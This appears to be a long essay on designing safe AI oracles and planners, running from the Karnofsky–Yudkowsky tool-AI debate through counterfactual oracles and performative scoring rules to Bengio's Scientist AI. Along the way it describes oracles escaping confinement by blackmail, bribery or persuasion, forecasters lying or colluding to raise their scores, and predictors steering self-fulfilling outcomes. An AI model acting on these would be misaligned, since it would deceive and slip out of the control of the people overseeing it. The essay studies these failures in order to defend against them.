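Karnofsky's procedure lets people ask what effect a plan will have on the water supply, or on anything else. Part of Yudkowsky's objection was that the question "what is the effect on X?" really means "what are the effects on X that I care about?", and a fixed routine would not be able to determine which effects to leave out.

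He gave the example of two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. An interface that describes both as "grandmother rescued" hides a difference that matters to her. He then imagined a plan that frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. If the AI doesn't know that people value music, it may not consider the loss worth mentioning. A programmer could tell it to report all changes to files, but then it might also have to report every change to its own internal files. Every action has a huge number of consequences, and a complete list would be too long for anyone to read.

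Yudkowsky stated the requirement in general terms. Let d(x) be the interface's description of an outcome x, and V(x) the value people place on that outcome. If d(x) = d(y) for two outcomes x and y, then V(x) and V(y) should not be far apart. Nobody can check this without knowing V at least roughly, and the Singularity Institute was finding V very hard to write down.

The designers of a road map can meet the requirement by hand, because they know that drivers care about distance, time, tolls and perhaps narrow roads, and they can print all of these. A general planner's users might care about almost anything its plans affect. Letting them ask questions helps the person who thinks to ask about music, but it won't help with an effect that nobody has thought of.

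Armstrong reached a similar view without relying on the details of AIXI, concluding that "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem". He considered scoring summaries by whether people in the future would agree that they were good. A planner could score well by changing the people: in his example, it takes over the world, rewires human minds to approve, and summarises the plan as a cure for everybody. An objective definition of a good summary avoids this, but the summaries would omit anything missing from the definition, such as human autonomy, and the plan could eliminate it.

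Armstrong also noticed that designers can't use the tool approach to choose the summary rule. If the AI lists several summaries of a plan, people can't tell which is best without knowing what the plan would really do. They could train the AI on toy problems, but success there doesn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect everybody. Armstrong thought spot checks were the best people could manage, and that they offered little security. Spot checks may be more useful than he thought if people carry out modest plans first and compare each summary with what happened. If a plan overwrote somebody's music collection, people could correct the interface afterwards, but they wouldn't have that chance with an effect that appears only in the largest plans.

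### Predictions in no fixed vocabulary

Karnofsky's restatement of his proposal in terms of AIXI raised a further difficulty. AIXI gives each program that fits its observations a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Suppose only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−12, a ratio of four to one. If the shorter program predicts that the next observation will be a 1 and the longer predicts a 0, AIXI gives the 1 a probability of 80%.

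The two programs in that calculation need not describe the world in the same way. One might track water in pipes and the other might track patterns on an enormous grid of cells. They share only their final output, a prediction of a sensory 1 or 0. A routine that answers "what will be its effect on the water supply?" would have to find the water supply inside each of infinitely many programs, if it is there at all.

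AIXI's goal has the same limitation. Its designers can ask it to maximise only quantities they can compute from its observations, such as a sensor reading of clean water, and have no way to ask for clean water itself. Yudkowsky proposed a much simpler version of the problem, set in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider can travel across this grid. The task is to specify a program that, given unlimited computing power, acts to increase the number of gliders without being told in advance what its world is made of. He described this as unsolved.

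A commenter thought the objection was overstated and that Karnofsky had conceded too much. The commenter argued that people could read AIXI's hypotheses because they are programs. AIXI favours short programs, which would probably make them cryptic, but nothing selects them for being hard to understand. The commenter also proposed sampling AIXI's predictions of its future observations. If its input included all of Wikipedia, it could print likely future versions, and people could look up the effects of its actions there. In a bounded version of AIXI, each output comes from one short program together with a proof about its value. People could reject any program or proof they didn't understand and take the next best.

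Wikipedia is a clever choice because it comes with a human vocabulary. But its articles contain what its editors believe, so a plan that fooled the editors would also produce reassuring articles. Reading the programs also still requires someone to work out what their parts represent.

Yudkowsky meant that people should look much harder at an equation before deciding that it does what they want, and said he wasn't claiming that AIXI's difficulties are universal. Only AIXI and similar designs completely lack a shared vocabulary. A PDDL planner's vocabulary is written in a file. MuZero falls in between, since it chooses among ordinary chess moves but predicts their results using states that nobody can read.

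### Google Maps and the Netflix Prize

Karnofsky answered with Google Maps, his usual example of a program that computes in an unfamiliar way but has a usable interface. He pointed out that it also works from limited inputs, yet makes good predictions about the world outside them.

Yudkowsky distrusted the analogy and called this style of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a different group of past cases and insists that AI belongs with them. He said that Google Maps was far simpler than a human brain, and that programmers don't arrive at AI by extending a route planner until it plans everything. Karnofsky found it plausible that advanced AI would need a different approach from normal software. But he didn't see why that would make it better to prove a system safe before running it than to build it and inspect it, and he asked for detailed examples of existing algorithms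 where inspection had failed.

I think another commenter gave a better reply to the Google Maps example, arguing that explaining a route is easy because human designers have already done the hard part of working out that a traveller would want a line drawn on a map. A planner for arbitrary problems has to work out for itself what would be useful to show, and if its designers define "useful" badly, it may try to trick the user into accepting a distorted plan. On this view, the route map shows only that people can design a good interface when they know the subject in advance.

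The dispute over whether anyone could explain the winning Netflix Prize blend remained a matter of intuition, though Karnofsky said he might look into it casually. He and Yudkowsky may have had different kinds of explanation in mind. For example, a developer could delete one of a customer's film ratings, run the blend again, and see whether the recommendation changes. This test gives a true and useful answer to "which of my ratings led to this?" without making the 107 algorithms easier to follow. It would help the developer improve recommendations, but it might not reveal a fault that appears only in unusual cases.

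Yudkowsky wrote that it was "not unthinkable" that people could develop something like Karnofsky's planner, a superhuman planning oracle that does not modify itself. Its thoughts would have to be either interpretable by people or translated without an algorithm that reasons about what humans understand. He thought either would "at the least be hard", and that with AIXI it would be impossible. He was doubtful partly because he suspected that people choose words by thinking about their consequences, even when speaking doesn't feel that way, so a machine that explains things well might have to do the same.

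### After 2012

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were still talking in October 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his own next job was to describe, as quickly as possible, a set of open problems in "Friendly AI", his term for AI with carefully designed goals. (MIRI is the Singularity Institute's later name.) Yudkowsky had earlier said that he meant to include the glider problem in a series on such problems.

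By 2022 large language models had changed the evidence, and Yudkowsky's colleagues took up the argument. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger recalled that Yudkowsky's best guess had been that AI would be small, clean and well understood compared with what deep learning produces. The systems that arrived were large and opaque, and they could talk. Soares and Bensinger said they too would have expected GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to give acceptable answers to simple ethical word problems, and that they had never thought this was the hard part.

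A critic in the comments quoted Yudkowsky's passage about the grandmother and her music. The critic took Yudkowsky to be assuming that any AI weak enough to be safe would struggle to predict which consequences people care about, and thought GPT-3 could already predict them well enough to act as a filter. The critic also thought that existing AI was closer to Karnofsky's picture than Yudkowsky had expected, since everyone was building systems that didn't modify themselves and could explain the consequences of their plans.

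Soares agreed that GPT-3 could handle the burning house. He read the example, "perhaps ahistorically", as being about how hard it is to specify exactly what you want, and he expected AI to learn fairly well what people want without much trouble. But he didn't think the explanations language models gave at the time were impressive in the relevant way, or that they would carry over to systems that understand consequences well enough to do engineering on their own.

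The critic seems right about the example as Yudkowsky wrote it. Yudkowsky asked, "Does the AI know that music is valuable?", and a language model does, for the purpose of listing effects. This makes the selection problem much less serious in practice for familiar effects, and no one had to write down V. It helps less with effects that no one has described, because the model learned what matters largely from what people have written.

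The critic also accepted that a serious worry remains about whether anyone can construct a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, that rewards a system for telling people what they need to know. A model that can predict that the grandmother would miss her records could mention them, or it could choose a description that avoids an argument. Which it does depends on what its training rewarded, so fluent language models weaken Yudkowsky's point about scoring the listener less than his point about music.

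The critic suggested a prediction on which the two sides would disagree. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, makes plans whose consequences it can't explain. If that inability is fundamentally hard to overcome, it should also be hard to train a similar system that can explain the consequences of its moves. Attaching a language model to a chess engine would not settle the question, because someone would still have to check the model's explanation, however fluent, against the engine's search tree.

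## Oracles that gain nothing by influencing the people who ask

Armstrong, who thought that summarising was nearly the whole problem with tool AI, also worked on a way to avoid that problem. His approach changes the oracle's reward so that the oracle can't get a higher reward by giving answers that change what people do. It leaves the oracle's internals opaque and doesn't rely on its explanations.

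The more obvious precaution is to confine the oracle to an isolated computer with a single channel for answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling a confined oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Even a perfectly confined oracle has to give answers, and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions that it could exploit this channel through blackmail, bribery, feigned benevolence, or answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. The paper also cites informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. The games are weak evidence about real systems, but they suggest that a text channel can be enough to change a guard's mind.

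An oracle with no incentive to escape can still affect what it predicts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors then lose confidence, and the company fails. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, which becomes true, or more accurate, because people hear it. Another example is the death that Bur's oracle announced to its patient.

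### What an accuracy score rewards

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting what it believes. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the score is ln p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers train language models to minimize the same quantity with the sign reversed. The guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

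Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without that assumption. In one of their examples a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts come true as stated, because f(p) = p at 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting the function into the logarithmic rule gives these expected scores:

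| Published forecast of a run | Probability of a run after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | −0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | −0.252 |

A forecast of about 97% gets the best score because near-certain events are easier to score well on. But that forecast is off by more than three percentage points and makes a bank run very likely. A forecast of 10% would have been accurate, and the bank would probably have survived.

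Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate once its own influence on the outcome is taken into account. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, if the forecast's influence is bounded. This is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. Errors above 5–10% were common in their simulations.

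A system trained to be accurate won't necessarily exploit this, because ordinary training on past data never rewards a model for changing the future. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways the behaviour could still arise. A model might search over possible answers by expected score, developers or markets might keep whichever models score best after deployment, or a model trained on historical data might generalise badly once its answers have influence.

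### Reward only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a deliberately pessimistic model, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle maximises reward and at least one of its possible outputs would let it escape and get the highest reward available. Such an oracle always picks an output that lets it escape. Its keepers could remove its incentive to escape by switching it off before anyone reads the answer, but that would also remove its incentive to give a useful answer.

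The counterfactual oracle restores a reason to be accurate by means of an occasional "erasure event", written E. It works like this:

1. People ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months. The oracle outputs a number o.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure happens. The probability is small.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read o.
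4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automated system waits until the value of F is known and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule S(F, o).

The reward is therefore R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. Take the squared-error rule S = −(F − o)², and write 𝔼 for an expected value. Then

𝔼(R) = −P(E) · [Var(F | E) + (𝔼(F | E) − o)²].

Nobody reads o in an erasure event, so o can't change the mean or variance of F in that case. The oracle can improve only the last term, which is zero when o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. P(E) only scales the total, so the best answer is the same however rare erasures are. A manipulative answer lowers the oracle's score in erasure events, and the oracle gains nothing from it when people do read the answer.

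This assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the draw or the automated judge, and that it can't tell the result of the draw before it answers. If it could tell that people would read its answer, every answer would earn 0 and it would have no incentive to be accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that people must not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

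Everitt and colleagues restate the argument with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what affects what, with special nodes for a system's decision and its reward. A system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. To act on the incentive through its answer, it also needs a chain from the answer to that thing. Leaving out the question itself, the cases are:

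```
Ordinary oracle:        answer → world state → reward
                        answer → reward

Answer read:            answer → world state
                        reward is always 0

Answer erased:          answer → reward ← world state
```

An ordinary oracle can influence the world through its answers and has an incentive to do so. A counterfactual oracle's reward depends on the world only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it. An answer that people do read can still affect the world, but this doesn't change the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this design as two parallel copies of the world, where the reward depends on the copy in which nobody reads the answer.

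These diagrams describe a system that maximises the reward its designers specified. If the oracle is an opaque trained network, it may have learned to pursue something else that happened to correlate with reward during training, and the diagrams wouldn't show this. The design is still useful because it removes one reason to manipulate people, but it can't be used to verify what a particular network has learned.

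### Predicting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested how much accuracy the design costs. They invented 26 companies, and gave company number i a profit of 26 − i if nobody sees a prediction. If investors and customers do see one, the profit becomes

0.7 × (undisturbed profit) + 0.6 × (prediction).

Company 20 has an undisturbed profit of 6. If the oracle publishes a prediction of 6, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only prediction that comes true after publication is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An ordinary oracle scored on published predictions would do best by announcing 10.5, which would raise the company's profit from 6 to 10.5.

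The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons that took a company's number and predicted that company's profit. It learned only from erasure events, and its mean squared error in those events fell to zero during training. Its error on predictions that people read did not fall to zero, because it kept predicting 6 for a company that would make 7.8 once people had read the prediction. According to the formula, a fully trained network is off by 30% of each company's undisturbed profit, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if the questions cover all 26 companies equally.

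The experiment confirms the algebra and measures the design's drawback. It doesn't test safety, because a network this simple has no model of investors and can't plan around them.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Someone who has just read "6" knows that the premise, that nobody reads the answer, is false. This is a drawback for an investor, but it matters much less for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions they can stop from coming true, so the right question is "what will go wrong if nobody hears about it?" That work also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model the system plans with, so no real answers have to be erased. But designers would have to be able to specify that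 model, which is harder with an opaque network.

Heitzig would rather ask what will happen once people have read the answer. Several answers might each come true if reported, as in the bank run, and a system that picks one of them is making a decision for its users. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of values chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. For company 20, one version of the rule starts with the profit the company would make if no prediction were published, then feeds each result back in as the next prediction, giving 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on toward 10.5. The oracle would report the range from 6 to 10.5. This assumes that publishing a range leads to a profit somewhere between those that its individual numbers would produce. The oracle then has nothing to choose, but the range can be too wide to be useful. In Heitzig's example of a startup whose chance of success depends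 on what its investors read, a version of the rule that covers every self-fulfilling forecast returns "10% to 90%".

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. People draw up a list of permitted answers, none of which could plausibly lead to the oracle's escape. At the extreme, the list is just "yes" and "no". For longer answers, people would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

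If L is a list of shares and the question is which will do best next week, the reward can be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where r(o) is the rank of the chosen share at the end of the week. The best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle can still make its own prediction come true, because investors may buy whatever it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

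The oracle's reward must also depend on only one question at a time. If the oracle could gain from the combined result of many questions, it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Using separate oracles can create the same problem. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possible messages, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. They trust all 32 options for each half, but nobody has established that all 1,024 combinations are safe. If people can't grade the first half until they have the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message and both gain from its effect. Grading and rewarding the first oracle before running the second prevents this.

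### Asking for plans

Planning is awkward for both designs because a plan has a result only if someone carries it out, whereas a share will have a price in three months whether or not anyone reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a counterfactual oracle will give a useful answer to "will this medical treatment work?" only if people do test the treatment when an erasure occurs, so that the judge can grade the answer against a result. That is feasible when the question names the treatment. If people ask the oracle to invent one, they aren't allowed to read the invention after an erasure, so a machine would have to make and administer a drug that no person had looked at. Using the erasure scheme for plans would therefore sometimes require a machine to carry out a plan that no person had inspected, which a planning oracle is meant to prevent.

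People could instead supply the plans themselves and ask for a conditional prediction about each one, such as how long the drive to Ford would take by each of the six routes. But they will drive only one route, so they can grade only one prediction, and the predictions determine which route they choose.

Hudson explains the resulting problem with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose that plan A succeeds half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. People will carry out whichever plan has the better forecast and score that forecast with the logarithmic rule. If the oracle is honest, they choose A, and its expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, they choose B, and its honest forecast for B has an expected score of −0.56. The oracle scores better by lying because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's, and the lie goes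 undetected because nobody tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule avoids this when there is one forecaster and the decision maker always takes the plan with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to specify which outcomes are good.

One remedy is to choose plans partly at random. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that this means sometimes choosing actions that are forecast to be worse. Hudson doubts that people could commit to carrying out a really bad plan, even rarely, and adds that very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of training data. Designers could combine random choice with erasure, so that a machine tries a random plan from the list only when nobody reads the forecasts. Random trials would then be rare, but every plan on the list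 would still have to be tolerable.

People could also let the oracle choose the plan and reward it according to how good the outcome is. This brings back the task of writing down what people value, and the oracle gains from results in the world, much as an agent does.

Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, and people choose the plan with the most favourable forecast from any forecaster. Suppose both forecasters lie about plan A by predicting 20%. People choose B, and both score zero. If one forecaster switches to the honest 50%, people choose A and its expected score rises to −0.69 − (−0.92) = 0.23, so the shared lie is unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium people choose the plan they would prefer if they knew the truth, and reports toy experiments in which this kind of training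 removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. It also assumes that the scores are the forecasters' only incentive, so it doesn't cover forecasters that could both gain something else, such as release, by agreeing on a lie.

All of these schemes except the one that rewards the oracle for results require people to know the candidate plans in advance. That makes them better suited to judging plans than to finding them, and finding plans is much of the reason for building a planner. A ten-step plan with 20 available actions at each step takes about 43 bits to specify, far more than the 5 bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. Asking for one step at a time keeps each answer short, but it works only if people can judge each step before they ask for the next, and some steps, such as the first turn of a Rubik's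 Cube solution, are hard to judge alone.

### Advice that everyone can read

An oracle that never manipulates anyone can still help the wrong person. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove results about this problem for an oracle that aims to help a defender without helping an attacker. They assume that users can trust the oracle's answers, so their theorems concern who benefits from good advice and do not address whether an oracle would steer its users.

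In their main model, the attacker and defender play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs, but they may lack the computing power to work out their best strategies. The oracle has that power but can't tell who is asking, so its advice is public, along with everything needed to interpret it. The theorem is that if the oracle gives the defender enough information to compute her best strategy in every game, the attacker can also compute his in every game. This is because anyone who has the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's best reply by solving a system of linear equations, which the model assumes the attacker can do.

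The theorem covers nearly all games of this type but excludes certain degenerate ones. It also assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can. It identifies a real drawback of advice only if a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computational complexity is true. Otherwise, the attacker might not need the oracle at all.

In a simpler example, two players don't know which of two places holds a treasure. Each searches one place, and they split the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, she gets three quarters on average, but if it tells both players, she gets half. Public advice can still help in some games. Mattsson and colleagues construct one in which revealing the situation in only two of four cases raises the defender's average payoff from a half to three quarters, while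 revealing it in all four leaves it at a half.

When the players' interests aren't strictly opposed, a well-meaning oracle can make the defender worse off. In one such game, the oracle can prove to an attacker that the defender is strong. An attacker who hears nothing then concludes that the defender is weak and attacks in force. The defender's expected payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. She would do better if the oracle could commit to saying nothing.

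Changing the reward does not prevent misuse, since an attacker can use an accurate forecast from a counterfactual oracle as easily as a defender can. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, asking follow-up questions that an honest user could answer more easily, encrypting advice for a known recipient, or giving only approximate advice. Most of these measures require the oracle's operators to know who is asking, much as Karnofsky's case depended on a well-meaning user.

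## Separating a predictor that has no goals from the code that plans

Armstrong's oracles still maximise a reward, though it is designed so that influencing readers doesn't increase it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, would rather train a system that has no goals. He thinks such a network could still predict the world accurately, including what plans would lead to and how people would react to them. Any planning would happen in ordinary code around the network, where people can read it.

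Bengio, Cohen and colleagues presented the idea, which they called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops the design, in Montreal in June 2025, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, divides agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants to limit the first two while increasing intelligence.

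In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio added a way to mark which training statements are known to be true. He also argued that goal-directed predictors are too rare for training to find one by accident. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned that argument into a theorem and listed its assumptions.

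### From text to a guarded answer

A network trained to continue web pages learns to write what the people who wrote them would write, including their mistakes and any aims they express. Bengio and colleagues would first have an automated process, which they call contextualization, rewrite the data. It would record as fact only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. Everything else would become a "communication act", a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. "The road from Colne to Dale is open" would become "the county website stated on 3 March that the road from Colne to Dale is open", which is true even if the road is closed. They specify what contextualization has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

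The predictor, written Q, takes a statement y and a context x and returns the probability that y is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is a fixed dataset of n records and P_0 is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. The prior might, for example, favour causal models with short descriptions.

Suppose the road is open 90% of the time after heavy rain. The website lists an open road as open 95% of the time, but it is slow to update and lists a closed road as open half the time. If it lists the road as open, the probability that the road is open rises to 0.855 / 0.905, or 94%. A river gauge then gives a reading that occurs on 2% of days when the road is open and 80% of days when it is closed. If the two sources err independently, this reading lowers the probability to 30%, but a model that imitates the website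 would still write "open".

In this design, "honest" means that the answer depends only on the prior, the data and the range of models considered. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over everything expressible in language, so developers would train a network to approximate it. The training objective, J, is zero only when the network matches the posterior. The network would start from scratch because existing language models have learned from unmarked text.

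A second learned model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question. If the question is whether the driver will reach Ford by noon, it might propose "the road from Colne to Dale is open". The predictor gives that statement a probability of 30%. Suppose it also puts the chance of arriving by noon at 90% if the road is open and 5% if it is closed. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 31%. The predictor can also estimate this chance directly, without the intermediate statement, and training penalises it if the two answers disagree.

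Developers can't expect this consistency without training for it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models break even simpler rules, such as the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone.

Whenever a record reports that someone claimed something, the Explainer has to include the truth of the claim among its intermediate statements. This gives the predictor practice at judging claims, which it needs because relatively few records are in factual form. Users can also see the statements, so they are this design's closest equivalent to an inspectable interface. In the averaging mode, the final answer is computed from the statements' probabilities. But users can't see why the predictor gave the road 30%, because the reason is in its weights.

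The scaffold decides what to release. A released forecast can change what it predicts, so the scaffold looks for a value q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where "do" means setting something by intervention instead of merely observing it. In the bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy this condition. Heitzig's answer to such cases was to report a set of values. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold pick one by a written rule, such as the lowest predicted harm, which would presumably select 10%. This is still a choice made on behalf of the bank's customers, but an auditor can read the rule.

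Finally, the guardrail checks whether an answer is safe to release. The designers specify a harmful event H, and the scaffold asks the predictor how likely H is with and without the answer. It withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | release nothing) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a chosen limit. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor's answer is 55%, but it estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7. On this scale, doubling a risk from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as raising it from a third to a half.

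The rule assumes that not answering is the safe default. That holds for a question about toxins but not for one about whether to evacuate a building, and Bengio and colleagues say cases like the evacuation question need a separate analysis.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

A footballer who wants to predict his team's result correctly can predict a loss and then play badly. LawZero uses this example of a self-fulfilling prediction to explain why accuracy alone isn't enough.

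Consequence-invariance is meant to keep training from rewarding this kind of influence. A training process has this property if it never selects a model for the effects of the model's answers on the world. A counterfactual oracle is still rewarded based on future events, but only when nobody reads its answer. The Scientist AI predictor, by contrast, learns only from a dataset fixed before training began.

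| Training may not | Training or the scaffold may |
|---|---|
| Reward answers because users approve of them | Penalise answers that differ from the posterior |
| Choose between saved versions by their errors after release | Choose between them by their fit to the fixed dataset |
| Update the network on the results of its own published forecasts | Record those results in a larger dataset for a later training run |
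| Penalise a predictor because its answers would cause harm | Ask it whether an answer would cause harm, and withhold the answer |

The last row is there because training a predictor to prevent harm would give it an incentive to distort its answers, and the guardrail relies on accurate ones. In his talk, Bengio also ruled out rewarding a network for effects it anticipates. If training counted expected future errors, for instance, a network could lower them by persuading its engineers to give it more computing power.

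The formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, training must treat a predictor the same way as its mirror image, which is the same predictor with those futures swapped. For example, suppose a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and its chance of moving right is whatever probability the predictor publishes, between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is accurate once published, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. A predictor could therefore steer the marker toward +5 by publishing 75% when the marker is below +5 and 25% when it is above.

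A consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the marker to +5. That would require a 75% forecast of a right move at −3, 0 and +3, but the predictor's forecast of a right move at +3 must equal its forecast of a left move at −3, and its forecast at 0 must be 50%. Steering the marker to 0 from both sides does satisfy this symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't prevent it. They prove that the exact posterior has the symmetry, but a partly trained network usually won't, so they require the symmetry only of the training process.

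Developers who followed these rules would have to give up some normal product development. Companies usually compare versions of a model on real users and keep the one that does better, which selects a predictor by the effects of its answers. The rule against this has to apply across successive versions as well as within one training run, so it constrains how the organisation chooses versions as much as it constrains the training algorithm.

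### The bound on dangerous predictors

This kind of training could still accidentally produce a bad predictor, such as one whose weights contain a search process with its own goals. Bengio thinks this is very unlikely, and in his talk he compared it to winning at Go by playing random moves. If about one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 moves, random play finds a winning line with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Similarly, a predictor would have to make a long series of errors that fit together to manipulate people into a catastrophe.

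The theorem calls a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with releasing nothing. It groups all possible predictors into bands with similar values of J, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. The bound is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

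R_shell is the largest fraction of networks in any band that are dangerous before training, when their weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band, at any point in training.

After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these fractions, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

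Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Even if C_bad were 10^100, the bound would be 10^−19,900.

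Now suppose that one mistaken belief, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", causes all 10,000 errors, and that 1% of the predictors in the band hold it. R_shell is then at least 0.01. If C_bad is 100, the bound is at least 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound gives no evidence of safety.

Bengio and colleagues offer the independence calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't rely on it. They also say in their appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors that matter for harm barely change the loss. That case seems closer to how neural networks usually fail, because one misunderstanding can affect thousands of answers.

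C_bad is a bigger difficulty. Networks that write fluent English are also astronomically rare among those with random weights, but training finds them reliably because its objective favours them. Rarity before training therefore offers little protection if anything in training favours dangerous predictors. Consequence-invariance removes the direct way this could happen, but an indirect way remains possible. For example, training might reach a given level of accuracy more easily with networks that contain a goal-directed search. Bengio and colleagues expect this effect to be small but don't prove it.

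| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds at every training step if C_bad limits what training does to the dangerous fraction | Proved |
| The predictor is confident where the posterior isn't on a vanishing share of queries | Proved, if training makes it converge to the posterior on the queries people ask |
| C_bad and R_shell are small for the harms that matter | Argued informally |
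| Answers from the exact posterior, filtered by the guardrail, are safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |
| Nobody has built the prior or dataset so that the posterior leads to harm | Assumed |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meanings inside the predictor | Assumed, with informal support |

The assumption about a whole deployment is stronger than it looks, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, and the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a risk budget to spread over all its answers, but leave the details to future work. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so a predictor that misses a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if nothing in the data points to that hazard.

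To test whether dangerous predictors are rare, the paper proposes training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many could refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it. Neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice.

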